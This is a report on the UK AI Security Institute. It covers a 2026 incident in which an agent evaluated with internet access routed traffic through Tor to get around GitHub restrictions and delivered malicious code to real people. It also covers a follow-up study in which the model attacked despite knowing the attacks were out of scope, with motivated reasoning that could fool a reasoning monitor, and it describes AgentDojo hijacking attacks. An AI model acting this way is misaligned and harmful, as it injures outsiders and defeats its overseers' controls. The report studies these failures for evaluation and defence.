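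This went on from July 25 until the morning of July 28, when AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reading its records within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, using both automated scanning and manual checks.

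Before disclosing the incident publicly, AISI reported it to GitHub, which confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The two organizations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

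OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents that summer. In Anthropic's cases, a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, and the model had been told that it had no connection. AISI had connected its tests on purpose. As AISI stressed, no agent had broken out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems, but the agents could reach the public through the internet connection without breaking out.

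### What AISI got wrong and what it changed

AISI named several mistakes of its own. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

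AISI had reasons to reconsider. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. A week before the incident, it published its study of cheating, in which one agent had set off a security alert. Two days later, it published early lessons from testing the systems AI companies use to monitor their own agents. Its researchers clearly understood the danger, but the institute had not applied that knowledge to its own cyber ranges.

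AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them:

- Staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring follows an evaluation in real time and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Evaluation designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit the possible damage in advance and check that the task can be solved as intended.

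The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped with this work. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned when the incident became public that detecting such behavior afterward would not be enough.

On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It called this the first phase, so the security work was unfinished, and some tests were still on hold.

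### Why Mythos 5 attacked real people

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had known that its targets were real. At one point the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", iTnews reported, but it also called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tried to settle this by experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published on October 23, 2026. In long runs, software periodically replaces the older part of an agent's record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and made up to 16 edits to it, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access invented the responses to its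 actions. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 samples, a small sample compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 31%. They point out that such a warning would normally be in the user's instructions, not in a summary. Even so, the experiment makes an honest mistake unlikely, because the model attacked even though it could give the right answer.

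Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's written reasoning favors whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them well. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

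To see how widespread the behavior was, they gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, as a share of runs, and the main reason models gave in their written reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
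|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
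| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it expected the attack to fail. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility far more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may act differently when it believes the internet connection is real.

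The findings also matter for monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept a false statement that the target is simulated and raise no alarm. Anthropic analyzed an incident of its own involving Mythos 5 and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the behavior for this reason. This is a good argument for technical barriers that work whatever the model believes. American guidance on responding to incidents followed in October, and in November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* on its cybersecurity website. It is aimed partly at organizations that test models with their safeguards turned off. It warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

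### Who oversees the evaluators?

AISI's job is to measure risks from AI, but in this incident it created one. It decided how much risk to take, investigated what went wrong and chose what to publish, while the people its agents targeted had no say in any of it.

In AISI's favor, it was open about the incident, publishing its account within a week, naming the models, and admitting errors of judgment that outsiders could hardly have discovered. The incident was embarrassing, but the later experiments produced useful evidence about two companies' models, which neither company was well placed to produce about its rival. AISI's standing does not seem to have suffered much. On September 22, while the highest-risk tests were still on hold, the prime minister committed Britain to work toward principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely. In *Towards technical best practice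 for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI expected to play a key role in this work, though it did not seek to impose requirements on developers. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still called the institute "highly effective".

AISI deserves only limited credit for this. The malicious code and the fake accounts had appeared in public on GitHub, so the institute could not have counted on keeping the incident secret. It also described the events favorably, calling the setting a "controlled evaluation" and the behavior exactly what AISI exists to uncover, although it had not planned for the attacks and lacked the controls to prevent them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

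AISI's disclosure shows that it was honest afterward, but the serious mistake came earlier, when it kept giving more capable agents the same internet access. An outside reviewer might have questioned that decision. Outside review can also help uncover what an organization misses in its own records, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. The company had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with the research nonprofit METR, it came across a set that its search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic might not have found it if it had not been preparing for an outside review. AISI said in August that it was auditing its own past evaluations for similar behavior, the same kind of search that missed an incident at Anthropic.

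AISI did face some outside checks, but all of them began after the attacks, and each had weaknesses:

- The NCSC has the expertise to judge AISI's security, but it belongs to the same government. AISI's parent department could offer little continuity, since the prime minister abolished it in the month of the incident.
- Anthropic received transcripts of the Mythos 5 runs and published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. A small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted versions. But the two teams discussed their findings as they worked, and each had something to protect. Anthropic would look better if the test setup was to blame, and AISI if the model was.
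- METR is outside both government and the AI companies, which makes it the most independent of the three. AISI invited it to conduct a review and negotiated the scope with it. In late October, AISI was still sharing the transcripts and access that METR needed.

The Federation of American Scientists complains that AI companies choose their own assessors. AISI also chose its own assessor, METR. METR's review still has value, but METR has no right to demand records that AISI prefers to withhold.

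Stronger oversight would have drawbacks. AISI often gets a model only shortly before launch, and waiting for outside approval could use up much of the time available for testing. Few people have both the technical skill and the security clearance to review its most sensitive tests. A reasonable compromise would be to require outside approval only when a test combines disabled safeguards with access to the open internet, and to agree in advance who will investigate if something goes wrong. The first rule would have required outside approval before the July evaluation began.

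## Open evaluation tools: Inspect and its counterparts in other countries

AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, a software framework that it released publicly in spring 2024. Anyone can download Inspect for free, change it, and use it to test any model they can reach through an ordinary account, without the special access that developers grant for pre-deployment testing. Research groups and other governments have adopted Inspect, and AISI has since added tools for analyzing scores, cutting the cost of tests and reading agents' transcripts.

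### How Inspect works

AISI's *Tutorial* for the software describes an evaluation as a task with three parts:

- a dataset, which is a table of questions ("inputs") with correct answers or grading instructions ("targets");
- a solver, the procedure that gets an answer from the model;
- a scorer, which compares the answer with the target and gives a mark.

The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. Others add instructions, have the model criticize its first draft, or run an agent that uses tools. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can change one and keep the others. To find out whether a model does better with a web browser, the researcher swaps the solver and reruns the same questions. To test another model, the researcher only has to change the model's name in the command. The framework's home page, AISI's *Inspect*, lists support for models from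 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other providers, and for open-weight models on the user's own machines.

An agent also needs an environment to work in. In the tutorial's hacking example, the model must find a hidden flag on an isolated Linux computer, using one tool that runs system commands and another that runs Python code. The solver runs a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The loop ends after at most 30 messages, and the model can submit up to three answers. The scorer only checks whether the answer contains the flag.

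Inspect runs outside this isolated environment, or sandbox, and sends the model's commands into it, so code the model writes runs only in the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, offers three ways to build one. Docker is the easiest to start with, Kubernetes can run more complex environments with many containers, and Proxmox gives the agent a full virtual machine, which provides stronger isolation for high-risk tests.

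The toolkit's guidance divides isolation into three questions: which tools the model has, whether it could break out into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the barrier around the host held, but the network was open. Even when software offers a strict setting, the tester has to select it.

After each run, Inspect writes a log with the settings, the model's output and the scores. Users can read it in a web browser or turn it into a table for analysis, with one row per question or one per run.

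### A small evaluation, from question to score

One of the tutorial's examples tests whether a model gives good advice on computer security. A row in its question file asks, "What attributes should I set on cookies for strong security?" Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and the target answer names three settings that make them harder to steal or misuse: Secure, SameSite and HttpOnly. The evaluation goes like this:

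1. Inspect reads the row and creates a sample with the question and the target.
2. The solver adds an instruction telling the model to answer briefly, as a security expert, and sends it the question.
3. Suppose the model replies, "HttpOnly, Secure, and SameSite=Strict." This is correct, but the wording and order differ from the target, so a program that looked for identical text would mark it wrong.
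4. The scorer therefore asks a language model, the grader, whether the reply matches the target. The grader marks it correct.
5. Inspect does the same for every other row, averages the marks, and records the score and its margin of error in the log.

The grader is a weak point in this procedure. Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers unless the user specifies a different grader. The tutorial's sample command uses a Google model to grade an OpenAI model. Some tests do not need a model as grader. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the scorer only compares letters, and Inspect can shuffle the options in case a model tends to favor one letter.

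Suppose the file has 200 questions and the model answers 150 correctly. Its score is 75%, but another 200 questions on the same subject would probably have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score would vary, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.031

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 6 percentage points, so it runs from about 69% to 81%. If the model answers 600 of 800 questions correctly, the score is still 75%, but quadrupling the number of questions only halves the margin of error, so the interval runs from about 72% to 78%.

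The formula assumes that the answers are independent of each other. This is a problem when testers repeat each question several times, as they usually do because a model's answers vary. If a model gets a question right once, it will probably get it right again, so a second attempt provides less information than a new question would. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of answers, where *m* is the number of attempts per question and *r* is the correlation between attempts at the same question:

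effective number = (questions × *m*) ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 200 questions, four attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, the 800 answers are worth only 320 independent ones.

| Test design | Answers collected | 95% interval around a score of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one attempt each | 200 | 69% to 81% |
| 200 questions, four attempts each, correlation 0.5 | 800 | 70% to 80% |
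| 800 questions, one attempt each | 800 | 72% to 78% |

A tester who put the 800 answers from the second design into the simple formula would report the third interval, which is too narrow.

### Better statistics: HiBayES

Real test results have more layers than this. Attempts are grouped by question, questions by subject and subjects by benchmark, and testers often run several models on all of them. Agent tests may also be so expensive that testers have fewer than 20 results to analyze. AISI's *HiBayES* introduced a free statistics package for such data in May 2025.

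HiBayES uses hierarchical models, which estimate performance at all these levels together and use data from other groups to inform the estimates for groups with little data. Suppose an AI model solves two of three tasks in one category but about 30% of the many tasks in similar categories. A simple average gives 67% for the small category. A hierarchical model gives an estimate between 30% and 67%, because two successes in three attempts could easily be luck.

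AISI tried HiBayES on three kinds of results. The first came from one AI model that had taken several benchmarks of different lengths. HiBayES could use all the data, while a conventional t-test would have required padding the shorter benchmarks or discarding results from the longer ones. The second came from two models, and HiBayES found differences between them similar to those from t-tests, so its advantage was mainly a fuller account of the uncertainty. The third came from GAIA, a test of AI agents on which models solved many tasks either every time or never. A statistical model that allowed for this pattern fit the results better than a standard one.

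### When to stop testing: optstop

Before they begin, testers usually decide how many attempts to make. This wastes money on questions where the result is soon clear and may leave too little for the uncertain ones. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a package that works with Inspect and ends parts of a test early.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, sets out the exact rule. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval for the model's success rate. The default is a 97% interval, which has a 97% probability of containing the true rate if the statistical model is right. Testing stops when

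upper end of the interval − lower end of the interval < δ,

where δ (delta) is a width that the tester chose in advance. If δ is 0.05, the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way. The package applies this rule both to single questions, to decide whether the model has attempted one often enough, and to whole groups of questions. A second rule stops the test when the interval has practically stopped shrinking, which optstop detects by fitting a line through the recent widths and checking that its slope is close to zero. If neither condition holds, the test runs to its planned end.

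The score determines how soon the first rule takes effect. By the simple formula above, a model with a 75% success rate would need about 1,400 different questions to narrow a 97% interval to 5 points, while a model with a 98% success rate would need only about 150. Few benchmarks have 1,400 questions, so the second rule is useful. But an interval that has stopped shrinking may still be wide, so readers need to know which rule ended the test, and the package records this.

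Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare. If every attempt fails, a 97% interval shrinks below 5 points after about 70 attempts, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of failing all 70. Missing a success rate that low could be a serious mistake in a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, for example. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ. The actual interval then has to shrink to 1 point, which takes about 350 attempts if all of them fail. This reduces the chance of missing a 1% success rate to about 3%.

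Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scores with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts. It changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and by 2.2 points at most. The savings were larger for detailed scores than for pass/fail results, because each detailed score provides more information.

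These savings may not carry over to the tests that cost AISI the most. The nine settings used public question-and-answer and writing tests, none of which involved agents. They also used ten attempts at each of 200 questions, which left many attempts to cut. AISI's own cyber tests use fewer runs, so there is less to save. The safeguard for rare successes was not triggered in the main experiment, where the lowest success rate was about 5%, although Pilditch validated it separately. In a simulation, the intervals were also too narrow, containing the true value only about 80% of the time instead of the intended 94%.

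AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests starting cautiously, by running the package on finished tests or in a "shadow mode" that reports when it would have stopped but lets the test continue. For tests of dangerous abilities, shadow mode seems the better choice until there is similar evidence from agents. Evaluators should also shuffle the questions, which Inspect doesn't do by default. Otherwise an early stop could leave out the hard questions at the end of a file.

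### Reading what agents did: Inspect Scout and Transect

If a model fails because of a refusal or a faulty tool, as in some of the transcripts AISI reviewed in 2025, its score is misleading, and more attempts make the score more precise without correcting it. In February 2026 AISI presented Inspect Scout, a tool for analyzing transcripts, in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. It developed the tool with Meridian Labs, an organization founded by Inspect's creator, J.J. Allaire.

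Scout runs "scanners" on transcripts and can process thousands at a time. A scanner can be a word search or a question that a language model answers about each transcript, such as whether the agent refused the task. Other scanners look for failed commands or for signs that the model detected that it was being tested.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows why log analysis takes some care. Researchers from AISI, the US center, METR, the RAND Corporation and other organizations ran the public hacking exercises in Cybench and got unexpectedly low scores. In some of the failed attempts, they saw agents declining important steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. They then wrote a scanner that searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase them in many ways. A keyword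 count would therefore have understated how much refusals were lowering the scores.

A scanner that uses a language model can recognize more kinds of refusal, but it also makes mistakes. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend reading some transcripts before designing a scanner and checking a sample of its results against human judgments. Their paper also describes a flaw that scores alone would not have shown. In AgentHarm, a public test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, error messages displayed a folder named "benchmark". Researchers realized only later that this could reveal to a model that it was being tested.

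For long runs, where a list of flagged passages is not enough, Transect uses Scout to produce a timeline of an agent's work. The tool, which AISI released in October 2026, shows what the agent did in each phase, how many tokens it used, and when it gave work to other agents, with links back to the transcript. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) applied the tool to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 that had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper about it. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the sub-agents.

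No one could read all of that closely in a reasonable time. The timeline showed that the agents spent most of their effort on practical operations and writing the manuscript, with little evidence of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. The evaluators could not have learned this from a grade for the finished paper. However, this was a single run, so it is weak evidence of how the model usually does research.

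The labels in the timeline also come from language models. Transect can ask several models to label the same passage and report how often they agree, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement does not prove a label right. Three models could all mislabel routine data cleaning as hypothesis testing, for example. Detecting such shared errors requires comparing the labels with an expert's.

### Shared tests, and who uses the tools

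Inspect provides the software for running tests but not the questions. To supply those, AISI worked with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute on Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests that Allaire introduced in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in November 2024. It covers coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, general knowledge and other subjects. By 2026 it had more than 120 tests, with over 200 separate tasks.

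The collection became too big for one software package. Tests have to stay the same over the years for their results to remain comparable, but different tests depend on different versions of other software, which can conflict. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* adds that thorough quality checks for every new test took too much work and discouraged contributors. Since May 8, 2026, contributors have hosted the code for new tests themselves, and Inspect Evals only lists it. This makes tests easier to share, but a listing is now weaker evidence of quality because most of the remaining checks inform users and don't block a test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) had already concluded from experience with the collection that evaluations need more statistical rigor and community coordination than ordinary software projects.

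A government or research group that wants to test frontier models needs more than software for running questions. It needs secure computers, controlled connections to AI companies, and enough computing power to run large open-weight models. AISI described how it had built all this in its Engineering Playbook, released on June 18, 2026, with links to code where it could publish it. The playbook has five layers:

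| Layer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Running reproducible tests with Inspect |
| Isolate | Matching the sandbox to the danger of the work |
| Connect | Auditing and controlling the cost of calls to model providers |
| Run | Giving researchers machines, data and computing power |
| Scale | Hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers |

*Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* says organizations can use these layers as a reference for "building their own AISI". That could be useful to countries that are only now setting up an institute, such as Germany. But AISI published the playbook five weeks before the July incident, so anyone who follows its advice on isolation should also read about the changes AISI made afterward.

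There is good evidence that other testers use Inspect. Apollo Research, a British organization that studies whether AI models deceive people, tried it for three months and then dropped its own framework, saying Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes to the code. More than 240 people had contributed by June 2026, although this doesn't show how many use the software or how often.

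AISI gathered most of this evidence itself, but the American government confirms an important part. CAISI, as the US center was then called, described Inspect as the framework it uses to run evaluations, and used it to build its system for detecting cheating. CAISI also reported in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it had suggested features for Scout based on its own needs. Because both governments use Inspect, they can exchange tests without rewriting them.

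### Tools from the United States, Singapore and Japan

NIST had its own open testing software before the US center existed. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes Dioptra, a platform for measuring how well machine-learning models withstand attacks. These include evasion, in which someone alters an input so that the model misreads it, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, and poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. Dioptra lets researchers swap datasets, models, attacks and defenses, much as Inspect lets them swap the parts of a task. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that open development began in 2022 and that the software remained a preliminary version until July 26, 2024 (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*).

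The US center adapted its main open test from AgentDojo, which researchers at the university ETH Zurich had created to study agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* lets users run the test in Inspect and adds new attacks. In one of them, hidden text tells the agent to send a personalized email to everyone its user has a meeting with, including a link that seems to lead to meeting notes but could belong to the attacker. CAISI reported that agents frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three risk areas it had added. The US center did this work in a joint exercise with AISI, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* now offers the test in the British collection as well.

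Singapore's Project Moonshot is closer to Inspect in purpose. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit set up by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched it in 2024. It combines ready-made benchmarks with tools for attacking a model's safeguards, and its web interface lets companies test a chatbot without writing code. Japan's AI Safety Institute released an open-source evaluation tool in 2025 that follows the institute's guide to evaluating AI safety. Both tools seem meant mainly for organizations that build or deploy AI products, and less for specialists who look for dangerous abilities in unreleased models.

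| Tool | Released by | Public release | Latest sign of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK institute | Spring 2024 | Documentation covers GPT-6 models (November 2026) |
| Dioptra | NIST | Preliminary version 2022, full version July 2024 | Version 1.1.0 available by May 2026 |
| AgentDojo-Inspect | US center | By February 2025 | Government catalog entry last changed in February 2025 |
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | 2024 | Not established |
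| Japanese evaluation tool | Japan's institute | 2025 | Not established |

Evaluation tools need maintenance because developers change their models and interfaces every few months, and neglected tools soon stop working with new ones. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists maintainers for Dioptra at NIST and at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. An old catalog entry suggests that AgentDojo-Inspect may no longer be active, but this is weak evidence, and the British collection also includes the test.

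### The case for open tests

In *Case study*, Allaire (2024) argued that open software would let outsiders check a government's methods, make it easier for new groups to start testing, and build trust with people who might be skeptical of AI. Allaire, as Inspect's lead developer, had an obvious interest in this argument, but experience since then supports much of it.

The clearest benefit of shared tools is that they save evaluators from duplicating work. Every serious evaluator needs sandboxes, logs and connections to many models, and none gains much from building its own. Apollo Research's decision to drop its own framework is good evidence of this benefit, because the framework worked and switching takes time. A poorer country or a university group has even more to gain.

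Outsiders can also repeat an open test. If a company thinks a published result is unfair, it can run the same questions with the same settings and show where the tester went wrong. This is a useful check on a government institute, and it doesn't require the institute's cooperation. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, but the log and the margin of error help a reader judge whether a difference matters.

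Dubois and colleagues hope for a "common language" across the field. When evaluators use the same terms, such as "solver" and "scanner", and record their results in the same format, one group can read another's logs without asking what each column means. The joint paper is a modest example, because two governments and several private groups could illustrate their advice with the same software.

Researchers also don't need permission from AI companies to use open tools. Once a model is on sale, a university can buy access and test it with Inspect the same day. Governments would like testing to happen earlier, but this part of the evaluation system would continue even if companies stopped cooperating with the institutes.

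### The limits of open tests

Published test questions and answers can get into a model's training data, which inflates its scores. Suppose a model's true success rate is 75%, but it has memorized the answers to 40 of a test's 200 questions. It gets those 40 right, plus 120 (75%) of the other 160, so it scores 80%.

A larger test doesn't help if the same share of questions has leaked. With 800 questions, 160 of them memorized, the score is still 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 83% and no longer includes the true rate of 75%. The extra questions make a wrong result look more certain because the margin of error accounts for chance but not for leaked answers.

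Tests that use fixed attacks have a similar weakness. If developers train a model to resist the hijacking attempts in a public test, a good score may show only that it resists those attempts. CAISI concluded from its work on AgentDojo that evaluations have to adapt, because new attacks can reveal weaknesses even in a system that has learned to withstand the old ones.

The most dangerous tests can't be public. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would itself help that person. Outsiders also can't rerun tests that use AISI's private cyber puzzles, though they can examine the software behind the results. Openness therefore provides the least assurance in the cases that matter most to national security, where the public still has to trust the institute.

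Two teams can run the same questions in Inspect and still get results that aren't comparable, because they may use different token limits, tools, instructions or graders. The number of answers a model may submit can alone make a large difference. If a model has a 40% chance of finding a flag on each try, and the tries are independent, it passes 40% of the time with one try and 78% with three. Institutes from several countries repeatedly encountered this problem when they tested agents together in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, drawing on the institutes' earlier exercises, warned that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

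Inspect makes such differences easier to find because its logs record the settings. A published score should therefore come with the log or, if the questions are secret, at least a list of the settings. Without the settings, readers learn very little from the fact that two institutes both used Inspect.

### NIST's sealed alternative

NIST took a different approach in July 2026, when its Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organizations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer models for testing. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores by model name on a leaderboard, with measures of uncertainty. In the program's overview and road map, NIST (2026) calls itself a neutral third party. It is neutral toward companies, since it doesn't sell models or let developers see the questions in advance.

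Sealed data addresses the problem of leaked answers and lets hospitals, laboratories or police forces contribute realistic material that they could not post online. NIST says it will protect both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not an official secret.

The program is still very small, having begun with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's (2026) announcement, all three tests concern image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None measures hacking, weapons knowledge or the other dangers that AI safety institutes focus on. The evaluation period was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. NIST's *FAQs* caution against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new data or tasks.

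Secrecy also makes a test's errors harder to find, because the people best placed to notice wrong answers or badly worded questions cannot see them, whereas users of a public benchmark can report its errors. Keeping a test sealed also requires the tester to control the computer on which the model runs. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions pass through those servers, and the tester has to rely on the developer not to keep them. This applies equally to the safety institutes' private tests.

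Testers can avoid part of this trade-off by publishing the software and keeping only the current questions secret. They could release old questions as they replace them, so that outsiders could check past results and look for mistakes. This would be harder for tests of weapons knowledge, because the questions remain dangerous after they go out of use. For those tests, an institute could let a few outside experts with security clearances inspect the questions and rerun a sample.

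## Coordinating industry: testing agreements and shared safety practices

An institute needs a model to run shared software on, and before a model goes on sale, only its developer can supply it. The US center has therefore announced testing agreements with five companies since 2024. It has also begun to publish voluntary practices for the whole industry. Six companies have promised the White House that they will police themselves, and three of them are planning a standards body that could take over some of this work.

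### Why rivals might need a go-between

Suppose a company finds that an unusual style of prompt gets its model to explain how to make a poison, and suspects that the same prompt works on other companies' models. A warning would make everyone safer, but it would also reveal to competitors that the company's safeguards had failed, and perhaps how it had built them. The easiest course is to fix its own model and keep quiet.

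A public institute doesn't sell models, so a company risks less by telling it about the prompt than by telling a competitor. The institute could try the prompt on other models and warn the affected developers without naming the company that found it. Working through the institute would also save paperwork, because five companies would need ten agreements (5 × 4 ÷ 2) to deal directly with each other but only five to deal with the institute.

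Companies also gain from common testing methods. A company that spends an extra month on careful testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If they all test for about as long, none falls behind by being careful. Buyers and officials could also compare the results, which is hard when every company designs its own tests. But a company with weak safeguards has little to gain from a fair comparison, and in a voluntary scheme it can decline to take part.

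### The American testing agreements

The US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says these memoranda of understanding set up the center's access to each company's major new models before and after release. The center and the companies would also study how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company would face no legal penalty for withholding a model.

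On May 5, 2026, the center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

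| | Announced in August 2024 | Announced in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Models supplied | Major new models | Frequently versions with reduced or removed safeguards |
| Other participants | UK institute, on feedback to the companies | Evaluators from across the US government |
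| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Stated aim | Advancing the science of AI safety | Understanding AI capabilities, national security risks and international competition |

Model versions with weaker safeguards are especially valuable for testing because they show what an attacker could get after a successful jailbreak. Testers also need the finished version to check its safeguards. NIST said that developers "frequently" supply the less protected versions, which suggests that they don't always do so.

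The center can bring in evaluators from other agencies, who also give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, so these evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons. But NIST describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary.

The emphasis moved from safety to national security between the two announcements, and the second does not use the word "safety". In 2024 the center planned to work closely with the UK institute on feedback to the companies. The 2026 announcement did not mention Britain, but in October AISI still named the US center among the technical authorities it works with.

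Companies may have commercial reasons to cooperate. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, noted that the agreements came as the Pentagon was making deals with major tech firms, and a company that sells to the government has reason to stay on good terms with it. The center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says it will support evaluating AI during procurement. If agencies act on those evaluations, a company could lose sales over a bad result, which would give the center some influence even without legal powers.

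### What the public gets to see

By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or give any results. The total includes tests before and after release, and the center may have tested some models more than once. The total therefore can't be compared with CEPA's figure for the UK institute, which counts models.

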